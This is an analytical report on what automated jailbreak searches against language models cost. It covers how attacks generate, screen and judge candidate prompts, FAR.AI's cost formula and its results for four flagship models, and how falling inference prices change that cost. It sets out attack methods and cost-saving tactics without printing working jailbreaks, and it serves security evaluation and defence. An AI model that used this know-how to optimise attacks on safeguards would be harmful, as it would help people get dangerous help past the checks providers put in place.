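# Falling inference prices and the economics of automated jailbreak search

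## Jailbreaks, automated search and the cost of a try

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add further checks in case the training fails. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the early ones by hand, often asking the model to play a character without rules. In automated jailbreak search, a program writes candidate inputs, sends them to the model under attack (the target model), checks the replies and keeps the candidates that work.

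An automated jailbreak search program can make up for a lack of skill by trying more times. Each try costs money, but the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen several-fold a year. Which attacks become affordable as the price falls, and what else limits them, depends on how providers charge, what safeguards stand between the attacker and the answer, what kind of search the program runs, and who is paying for it.

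### What a try costs

Developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to a model and get text back. They charge by the token, the unit in which a model processes text. A token can be a whole word, part of one, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens is roughly 75 English words. Input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model generates) have separate prices, and output usually costs several times more. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

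In late 2026 the strongest public models cost about the same. Anthropic, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives the same prices for OpenAI's flagship. Small models cost far less. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Suppose a jailbreak try sends 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, and gets 1,000 back. It costs 4.8 cents on either flagship and 0.06 cents on Luna, an eightieth as much.

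Hidden reasoning can raise the cost of a try well above that. Many current models work through a problem in text that the customer never sees, and OpenAI bills this text as output. If the flagship in the example spends 5,000 tokens reasoning before it answers, the try costs 24.8 cents, about five times as much. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, note that higher reasoning settings also generally make a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more room to notice that something is wrong. Discounts can lower the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers batch processing at half the standard rate and charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input, meaning text that the provider has already processed in an earlier request.

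Querying the target model is only part of the cost of a search. The attacker may also pay for an attacker model, which writes or improves the attacking prompts, and for a judge, a model or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attacker can use any cheap model that does these two jobs well enough, but anyone who wants help from a flagship model has to pay the flagship's price. Price cuts on small models and on flagships therefore lower different parts of the cost.

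### What stands around a deployed model

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a fairly complete set of defences. Refusal training teaches the model to decline prohibited requests, including those where the user disguises the intent. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate models, read inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. The classifiers for cyber and biology misuse read the answer as the model generates it. In higher-risk cases, a flag can pause generation while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If that model classifies the text as disallowed, the user never receives it. Flagged activity can also trigger a review of the account's other conversations, which helps distinguish persistent misuse from legitimate security work that looks similar in any one exchange.

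According to Anthropic, its safeguards on Fable 5.2 flag many biology and cybersecurity queries and send them to a less capable model, which answers instead. A reply therefore doesn't prove to an attacker that the attack got through, since the weaker model may have written it. Anthropic says it also keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts defences by where they act: on the incoming prompt, in the developer's standing instructions to the model, in the model's training, during generation, or on the finished answer. Some developers have built these defences much better than others. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found that some frontier models cost more than a hundred times as much to break as others.

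The layers also affect a long search differently. A refusal or a blocked answer stops one try but doesn't change the price of the next. Account review can stop the whole series, and a program that sends thousands of harmful requests, nearly all of which fail, leaves the kind of trail that such a review is meant to detect. This is the main reason why the price of a token doesn't by itself determine how feasible a long search is.

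Most of this applies only to hosted models, which run on the provider's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on a machine they control, so there is no account to close. An attacker can also leave out the outer classifiers and weaken the model's refusals through further training. Open-weight models matter here mainly as tools. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write harmful test requests, and used other open-weight models to rate those requests because proprietary models frequently refused.

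### One answer, or a whole domain

The survey by Xu and colleagues defines a successful jailbreak precisely enough for a program to use the definition. *M* is the target model, and *P* is a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation *T* to the request and sends the result, *T*(*P*), to the model, which returns the reply *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(*R*, *P*) is true, meaning that the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge compares the reply with *P* rather than *T*(*P*) because the transformation may have hidden that intent.

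This definition doesn't require *T* to work on any other request. A jailbreak may extract one answer and fail on the next question, in which case the attacker has to search again. A universal jailbreak is a transformation that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack works, above 75%. They measured it on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

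A universal jailbreak makes the search a one-off expense. Suppose a search costs $300 and each use of the jailbreak costs 5 cents. An attacker with one question pays $300.05 for the answer, while an attacker with a thousand questions pays 35 cents for each. Anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak pays only the 5 cents. Fixes limit this reuse. OpenAI has a process to reproduce and fix newly discovered jailbreaks and adds them to its regular tests, so the number of uses that share the $300 depends on how long the jailbreak goes unnoticed.

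### The search loop

In every automated search, a program repeatedly proposes a candidate, queries the target with it, has a judge score the reply, and keeps or discards the candidate. The FAR.AI test is a good example of this cycle at scale because its designers had to economise much as an attacker would.

The researchers started with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million candidates. They drew 1,000 candidates at random and had an experienced tester assemble another 500. Testing all 1,500 on the full set of 360 harmful requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they screened the candidates in stages. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain, and it advanced in a domain only if it worked on at least four. Those that advanced were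 tested on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half were then tested on all 72 requests in the domain. The first round took 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full test, and later rounds covered only the few candidates that remained.

The judge in this test was a set of three automated evaluators built on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. They scored whether the reply complied, whether it addressed the actual request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. On 600 replies labelled by people, the judge wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Both errors cost an attacker money. Missing nearly a quarter of successes means paying for about 30% more tries per recognised success. The evaluators also did not check whether the harmful content was correct, so an attacker who means to act on it would have to check that some other way.

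Search methods differ mainly in how they propose the next candidate and in what they need from the target:

- Random sampling of variants combines known techniques, or makes small random changes to a text, and tests whatever comes out. Ordinary access to the target is enough.
- Refinement by an attacker model has a second language model read the target's reply and rewrite the prompt accordingly, over many rounds. This too needs only ordinary access.
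- Optimisation using a model's internals calculates how small changes to the input would shift the output, and follows those calculations towards an input that makes compliance more likely. It needs the weights (the model's parameters), so against a closed model an attacker has to run it on a stand-in and hope that the result carries over.
- Search on block-or-allow feedback relies only on whether a safeguard stopped each query, and pieces together an attack from a large number of these yes-or-no results. It does not need the weights.

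According to Xu and colleagues, most published attacks need no access to the model's weights. They regard the attacks that work on whole prompts as the broad practical threat, because these take fewer queries and less computation per candidate. They also find that the more advanced automated methods are expensive to scale.

That expense limited FAR.AI's test, which used only fixed candidates written in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a recent technique for attacking models without access to their internals. They think such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed candidates tend to stop making progress. But they consider an adaptive search affordable for a handful of prompts and "prohibitive" across a sweep as large as theirs. That judgement depends partly on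 prices, so it could change if tries become cheaper.

However, more tries of the same kind may achieve nothing. None of the 1,500 candidates was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers could put only a lower bound on the cost of finding one for these models, because a failed search cannot establish that one exists.

### Who is searching

An attacker needs queries, accounts, time and skill as well as money, and some of these can substitute for others. On the two models where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, the 500 candidates assembled by the experienced tester yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the 1,000 random ones. Someone with that experience needs far fewer tries, and so gains correspondingly less from a lower price per try. The effect of a price cut also depends on the attacker's goal, and it helps to distinguish three cases.

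Casual users want an answer or two, out of curiosity or malice, and will not spend long getting it. They mostly copy jailbreaks that others have posted instead of searching for their own, and these often stop working because providers patch widely shared prompts. Many pay a flat subscription or nothing, so token prices barely affect them. Cheaper search can still help them indirectly if someone else pays for it and publishes the results.

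For an attacker out to make money, such as a fraudster or a seller of malicious software, a search is worth running as long as the expected return exceeds the expected cost. Each fall in inference prices therefore makes schemes with smaller returns viable. But if an open-weight model or a poorly defended hosted one can do the job, breaking a well-defended flagship model is worthwhile only if the extra return exceeds the extra cost.

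Ideological and state actors may not care about profit, so a defence that only makes misuse unprofitable would not deter them. Timm and colleagues cite lone attackers who used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and in daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Their budgets vary widely. A million tries at 4.8 cents come to $48,000, which is trivial for an intelligence service but probably out of reach for a lone attacker. A large fall in price would therefore change little for a state but could change a lot for a small group with a strong motive and little money. Either would still have to get a million suspicious requests past the provider's account reviews.

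## What it costs to find a working jailbreak

Most of the money in an automated search goes to candidates that fail, so a working jailbreak can easily cost hundreds of times as much as a single try. The most detailed public estimate of that cost comes from FAR.AI's leaderboard. Timm and colleagues published their formula with their results, so readers can see which parts of the cost depend on the price of inference.

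### The cost formula

In outline, the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak is:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

An attempt means trying one candidate on one harmful request, and its price is the cost of the tokens it uses. Some candidates include a scripted follow-up message, so an attempt can take more than one query.

The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how common working jailbreaks are among them. If one candidate in 50 works and the attacker tries them in random order, finding one takes 50 attempts on average.

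The number of attempts per candidate needs more explanation. An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak has to know that a candidate works reliably, and a few successes can't establish that. A candidate that works on 8 requests out of 10 might work on 80% of the whole domain, or on 60% with some luck. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate how many requests it takes to distinguish a true success rate of 75%, their bar for a universal jailbreak, from one of 85%. They allow a 5% chance of accepting a candidate whose true rate is only 75%, and require an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The standard formula for the sample size gives:

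*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

This rounds up to 103. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. The number of attempts depends heavily on that gap. Distinguishing 75% from 80% takes 441 attempts, while distinguishing 75% from 95% takes 21. An attacker who can accept some uncertainty therefore needs far fewer attempts, and one who wants a single answer doesn't need this test.

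To avoid running 103 attempts on every candidate, the attacker in the formula first applies the same screen as the researchers, sending 8 requests and keeping the candidate only if at least 4 succeed. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% passes this screen about 97% of the time, while one with a rate of 10% passes about once in 200.

Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and one candidate in 50 is universal. Screening takes 8 attempts per candidate, and the 5% that pass take another 95, for a total of 103. The average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, so testing 50 candidates takes about 638 attempts and costs about $6.40. Without the screen, it would take 50 × 103 = 5,150 attempts and cost $51.50. An attacker who screens pays about an eighth as much at the same token prices.

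The price per attempt is the only term in the formula that changes with token prices, and it multiplies all the others. If it fell to a tenth of a cent, the same search would cost 64 cents.

The full version adds a correction for near-duplicates, because Timm and colleagues regard a model with ten separate weaknesses as more exposed than one that is vulnerable to ten variations on a single idea. They measure the similarity of two candidates by dividing the number of building blocks the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out blocks that every candidate contains. They then multiply the cost by a redundancy factor, which is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* if *n* working candidates carry equal weight and each pair has similarity *r*. The cost doesn't change if the candidates have nothing in common. If ten candidates have a similarity of one third, they count as only 2.5 distinct ones and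 the factor is 4, which would raise the $6.40 in the example to $25.50.

The corrected figure is probably too high for the attacker in the formula, who stops at the first success. Someone who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones resemble each other. The correction makes more sense for an attacker who searches outside the pool, or who needs a second idea after the provider patches the first.

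### Results for four flagship models

Between late June and mid-July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

Half of the 360 harmful requests are technical questions that ask for dangerous information, so leaving out the stated purpose doesn't make them harmless. Two outside specialists rated each of these. The other half are less technical and openly state a harmful aim. Each domain has 36 requests of each kind, so a candidate jailbreak that worked on only one kind could reach at most 50% and would miss the 75% bar.

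They also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The successes in the main test therefore come almost entirely from the jailbreaks, not from repeated attempts.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
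|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending per universal jailbreak found by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost of finding one, chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of finding one, biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
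| Estimated cost of finding one, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of finding one, explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of finding one, cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with one in 16 of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and one in 56. If both kinds of candidate cost about the same per attempt, the expert's experience was equivalent to a 12-fold fall in token prices on Grok and a 26-fold fall on Gemini.

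The expert did not find new kinds of weakness, though. The ten combinations of these two models with the five domains ranked in nearly the same order by success rate for random and expert candidates (a rank correlation of 0.93). So random search seems to be a good guide to where a model is weak, even though its cost is higher than what a skilled attacker would pay.

Newer models did not always cost more to break. The expert candidates found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had already resisted the whole set.

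Biology is the only domain where random search failed on all four models, and the providers' outer checks may explain why. All four providers' systems rejected more than 80% of biology requests sent without a jailbreak before the model generated anything. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system rejected at least 97% of biology requests but none in the radiological and nuclear, explosives and cyber domains, where random search succeeded. Outer checks can't fully explain the results for the stronger models, however, because OpenAI's system let most chemical, nuclear and explosives requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol and the search still found no universal jailbreak.

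### Why one model has several prices

The $58 and $278 averages are what the researchers spent on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying each average by that number gives a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop long before spending that much.

FAR.AI also gives averages of this kind for single domains, and these can be lower than the overall one. Its launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber, less than half its overall average. This is possible because the overall figure counts each jailbreak once, even if it works in several domains. Suppose a search spends $100 in each of five domains and finds the same four jailbreaks in all of them. Each domain then has an average of $25, while the overall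 average is $500 divided by four, or $125.

The technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks that random search found were universal in only one domain, and none were universal in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the launch article's claim that the $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

The domain estimates in the table instead give the cost for an attacker to find one universal jailbreak, confirm it on 103 samples and stop. They also include the correction for near-duplicates. The change of method matters most in cyber. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average ($24), but by the corrected estimate ($206) it is the most expensive of the four domains where the model was jailbroken. Many of the cyber jailbreaks were probably variations on a few ideas. If the correction is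 too harsh, as argued above, the cost to a real attacker lies between the two figures.

The ranking of the models is much more stable than the dollar amounts. Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro on either measure, and it stays cheaper when the researchers vary their assumptions. Screening changes the amounts most. The median cost across the five domains for Grok 4.5 is $925 with no screening, $122 with 3 screening samples and $164 with 8. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is about $3,300, $285 and $393. With 30 samples, the medians rise to $323 for Grok 4.5 and $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro because the screening itself becomes expensive.

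The figure of $14,200 is a lower bound. When no candidate works, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers assume that about three candidates in the pool work, the highest number still plausible at 95% confidence after every candidate tested has failed. They then calculate what an attacker would need to spend to find one. The bound therefore applies only if a universal jailbreak exists and the attacker searches in the same way.

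The $14,200 bound is also rough. It is identical for all twelve combinations of model and domain where the search failed, so readers can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. It is also the same with and without screening, although by the formula an attacker who drops nearly every candidate after 8 attempts should pay far less than one who always runs 103. The bound also depends on mid-2026 prices. If the price per attempt fell tenfold, the same failed search would support a bound of only $1,420, even though the model's safeguards had not changed.

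### What the dollar figures leave out

All these estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the building blocks, the program that combines them, the test requests and the judge. Anyone else would have to build a substitute. The added cost, mostly for skilled labour, is hard to judge. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that a simple web search turns up the components of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes, but that a reliable judge and a good set of test requests take more work. It also warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price.

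The formula includes only the cost of the target model's tokens. The judge's tokens would add to that, though the judge here was a small model. More importantly, the formula leaves out account suspensions and the time and money it takes to replace a suspended account.

Other choices probably make the estimates too high for the two weaker models. The researchers ran both at their highest reasoning setting, but an attacker can often choose a lower one, which costs less and generally makes the model easier to break. The judge also missed nearly a quarter of the real successes, and the formula doesn't account for anything the attacker might learn from one candidate about which to try next.

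The main gap in the test of the two stronger models is that it didn't include adaptive attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. An adaptive search might find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200 or cost far more and find nothing, and a test with fixed candidates can't show which.

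Developers have also released new flagships since July. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing, but gives no cost figure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, covers some newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's dollar figures, because breaking the safeguards on one request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Converting a percentage into a cost would also require knowing the length of each attempt and the rate at which further attempts add successes.

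### Hours, computation and calls

Researchers measure the effort of jailbreaking in several other units, and the choice can change which model looks safest or which attack looks strongest.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how long it takes to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. If a specialist's time is worth $100 an hour, 7 hours come to $700, and the tokens for an interactive session of that length may cost little by comparison. Cheaper inference matters to such an attacker mainly if a program can do some of the specialist's work.

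*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of finding a jailbreak in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). It builds on the work factor, cryptography's term for the effort needed to break a system. Processing *L* tokens with a model that has *N* parameters takes roughly 2*NL* FLOPs, so 1,000 tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters take about 16 trillion. The paper's formulas add up the computation used by the target, the judge and, if there is one, the attacker model. For attacks that use the target's internals, they also include the computation needed to work out how to change the input.

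Each pair of model and attack has its own risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of queries, up to ten, the curve plots the average computation used per request (horizontal axis) against the share of requests on which the attack succeeds (vertical axis). Computation on a request stops once an attempt succeeds. The main summary figure is the average computation per request at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

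The study covers ten small open-weight models. The table shows results for four of them on HarmBench, a public set of 200 harmful requests. PAIR has an attacker model rewrite the prompt after each failure. JailBroken disguises the request in one of eight standard ways, picked at random. The table gives computation in trillions of FLOPs.

| Target model | PAIR, success within 10 queries | PAIR, computation to reach 50% | JailBroken, success within 10 queries | JailBroken, computation to reach 50% |
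|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B (final version) | 79% | 72.4 | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 38.9 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 31.3 | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 75% | 44.8 | 83% | 24.5 |

PAIR has a clearly higher success rate on Qwen3-4B, but JailBroken reaches the halfway mark with about a third less computation. The ranking of target models also depends on which measure is used. PAIR succeeds slightly less often against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, than against Tulu3-8B. But Qwen3-4B-SafeRL looks much weaker when measured by computation, at 44.8 compared with 72.4 for Tulu3-8B.

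Part of that reversal comes from model size rather than safeguards. Tulu3-8B has twice as many parameters, so each token takes about twice as much computation, which makes the model look more robust when attack effort is measured in FLOPs. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware does pay for the extra computation, but a customer of a hosted model pays the provider's price, which may not rise with computation.

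Increasing a model's size also protects it against some attacks much more than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For GCG, an attack that uses the model's internals to search for a suffix, the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold. For JailBroken, it rose 2.8-fold, and the success rate within ten queries fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, so the larger increase for GCG gives little protection.

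Training can also reduce the computation needed for a jailbreak. Tulu3 was released at several stages of its training, and JailBroken needed 52.4 trillion FLOPs to succeed on half of the requests at the first stage after pretraining, then 40.9 trillion and finally 25.7 trillion. The extra safety training of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL made it harder to break with PAIR but easier with GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67% of requests. For that model, the computation JailBroken needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end, so a single figure per model, in any unit, hides differences of this size.

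*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring attacks in FLOPs because outsiders generally can't measure FLOPs for closed models, and because two attacks that use the same computation may send very different numbers of queries to the target, where the provider can limit or notice them. The paper instead counts target calls, meaning replies generated by the target model, and reports attacker-model calls separately. Its measure, ASR@*B*, is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the first *B* target calls succeeds.

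They used it to compare 11 published attacks, and the most successful one depended on *B*. In TAP, an attacker model develops several lines of rewriting and drops the weak ones. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of the request. On the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP still led at 100 calls, with 85.0% against 54.5%, so a ranking from one target model may not hold for another.

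More elaborate methods didn't reliably do better. Averaged over five target models, Best-of-N, which uses no attacker model, succeeded on 81.3% of requests within 100 calls, beating six of the seven attacks that use one. The exception, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% with an average of 3.9 target calls, but it made many calls to its attacker model. He and colleagues found no attack of this type that needed few calls to both the target and the attacker model. The targets in this comparison were much older than the flagships in FAR.AI's test, so the success rates are not a guide to current models.

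Whether using an attacker model to reduce target calls saves money depends on the prices of both models. Suppose one method needs 4 target calls and 40 attacker calls per answer, and another needs 40 target calls and no attacker model. Take the earlier example prices of 4.8 cents for a try on a flagship and 0.06 cents on a small model. With a flagship target and a small attacker model, the first method costs 21.6 cents and the second costs $1.92. If the target is also a small model, the second method is cheaper, at 2.4 cents compared with 2.64 cents for the first. Counting only target calls would make the first method look ten times better in both cases.

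Dollars are the right unit for measuring what an attacker can afford, but a fall in the dollar cost of a jailbreak could mean weaker safeguards or just cheaper tokens. To tell these apart, evaluators would need to publish the number of target calls and tokens alongside the dollar figure. Anyone could then recalculate the cost at new prices.

### What the money buys

None of these units measures whether the answer is any good. He and colleagues grade replies as well as counting successes, but they grade how specific and convincing a reply is, and a confident wrong answer can be both. Timm and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it contained at least half of the harmful items expected for that request, and they took the expected content from the answers of the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

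A success in their test therefore shows only that the flagship gave much the same kind of information as a model that anyone can download. An attacker has little reason to pay even $58 for an answer that DeepSeek would have supplied. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much the replies would help someone cause harm. Developers may start to grade jailbreaks more systematically by the capability they add. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how broadly they apply and how easy they are to deploy.

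A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, an effect that researchers call the jailbreak tax. One plausible reason is that the model has to work through the request's disguise as well as answer the question. The tax can be expressed as the share of normal performance lost under the jailbreak. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%.

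A drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% adds little to the cost of a correct answer. At 5 cents an answer, that cost rises from 6.25 cents to 8.3 cents. The drop matters much more when a plan has many steps. If ten answers all have to be right and the errors are independent, the chance of success falls from about 11% to 0.6%. An attacker with enough expertise can spot a wrong answer and ask again, but a novice, who stands to gain most from the model's help, usually can't tell that the answer is wrong.

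Timm and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely for safety on jailbreaks making a model less capable. They cite *The jailbreak tax*, by Nikolić and colleagues, as showing that this can happen, but they also cite a 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities*, which indicates that the effect disappears as models become more capable. An attacker who jailbreaks a current flagship model should therefore expect answers about as good as those an ordinary customer gets.

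## How fast inference prices have fallen, and for whom

FAR.AI calculated its dollar figures at mid-2026 prices. How quickly they go out of date depends on whether the attacker is paying for a fixed level of performance or for the best model on sale. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen several-fold a year since 2023. The price of the best model has both risen and fallen, and OpenAI charges at least four times as much per token for its flagship in December 2026 as it did for GPT-5 in 2025.

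### The price of a fixed level of performance

Hardly anyone still buys the GPT-4 of March 2023, so its price is a poor measure of what the same work costs now. Researchers instead estimate a quality-adjusted price, the lowest price at which a customer can buy a fixed level of performance from any model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. It takes the score an older model achieved on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and finds each later model that reached that score at a new lowest price. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time, and the slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

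On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged with input weighted three times as heavily as output. GPT-4 Turbo matched that score for $15 in November 2023, GPT-4o for $7.50 in May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro for $2.19 later that month and Gemini 2.0 Flash for $0.18 in February 2025. That is a 208-fold fall in 23 months, and the fitted line falls about 16-fold a year. The rate depends on the benchmark, since the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

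Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, needs some caution because it rests on four models released within seven months. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold rate comes from extending the fitted line to a full year. Epoch AI is unsure that the fastest trends will last. It also warns that developers may train on benchmark questions, sometimes by accident, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is.

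A price per token also ignores how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason, because they generate far more text than others for the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the problem by pricing the whole job. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark, including its reasoning, by the price of those tokens, and then fitted this equation:

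log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t*

Here *t* is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score), which gives more weight to each extra point near the top of the scale. For a fixed score, the price changes by a factor of *e*^β₂ each year. Using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that this price fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, they had only 19 models, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

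Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's: they count all the tokens, they have many more models, and their data start later and so miss the first years of a new technology. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it dropped its data from before 2024. Counting tokens probably explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI compared the fall in price per token with the fall in price for the whole evaluation in six of its trends, and the largest difference was 400-fold a year against 200-fold.

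The third estimate looks far lower because, unlike the others, it tracks prices within tiers of models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models mostly by price into economy (below $0.50 per million input tokens), mid-tier (up to $5) and flagship (above $5). For each tier, Du fitted an exponential decline to 62 prices collected by hand. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. For flagships, the fitted line explains only 3% of the variation in price, so there is no clear trend. The other two lines are also rough, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation.

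Du's half-lives leave out most of the improvement in quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 per million input tokens outperforms GPT-4 at $30 on most benchmarks, but the two models fall in different price tiers. Sorting by price also flattens each tier's trend, because a model leaves its tier once it becomes cheap enough. The half-lives are a better guide to what customers pay if they always buy from the same tier.

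| Study | What it holds fixed | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score | A million tokens | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Running the whole benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Price tier | A million input tokens | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier), no clear trend (flagship) |

### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone to separate technical progress from competition. Anyone can host these models, so their price should stay close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that inference prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token. Du cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion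 parameters per token, which cuts computation 18-fold.

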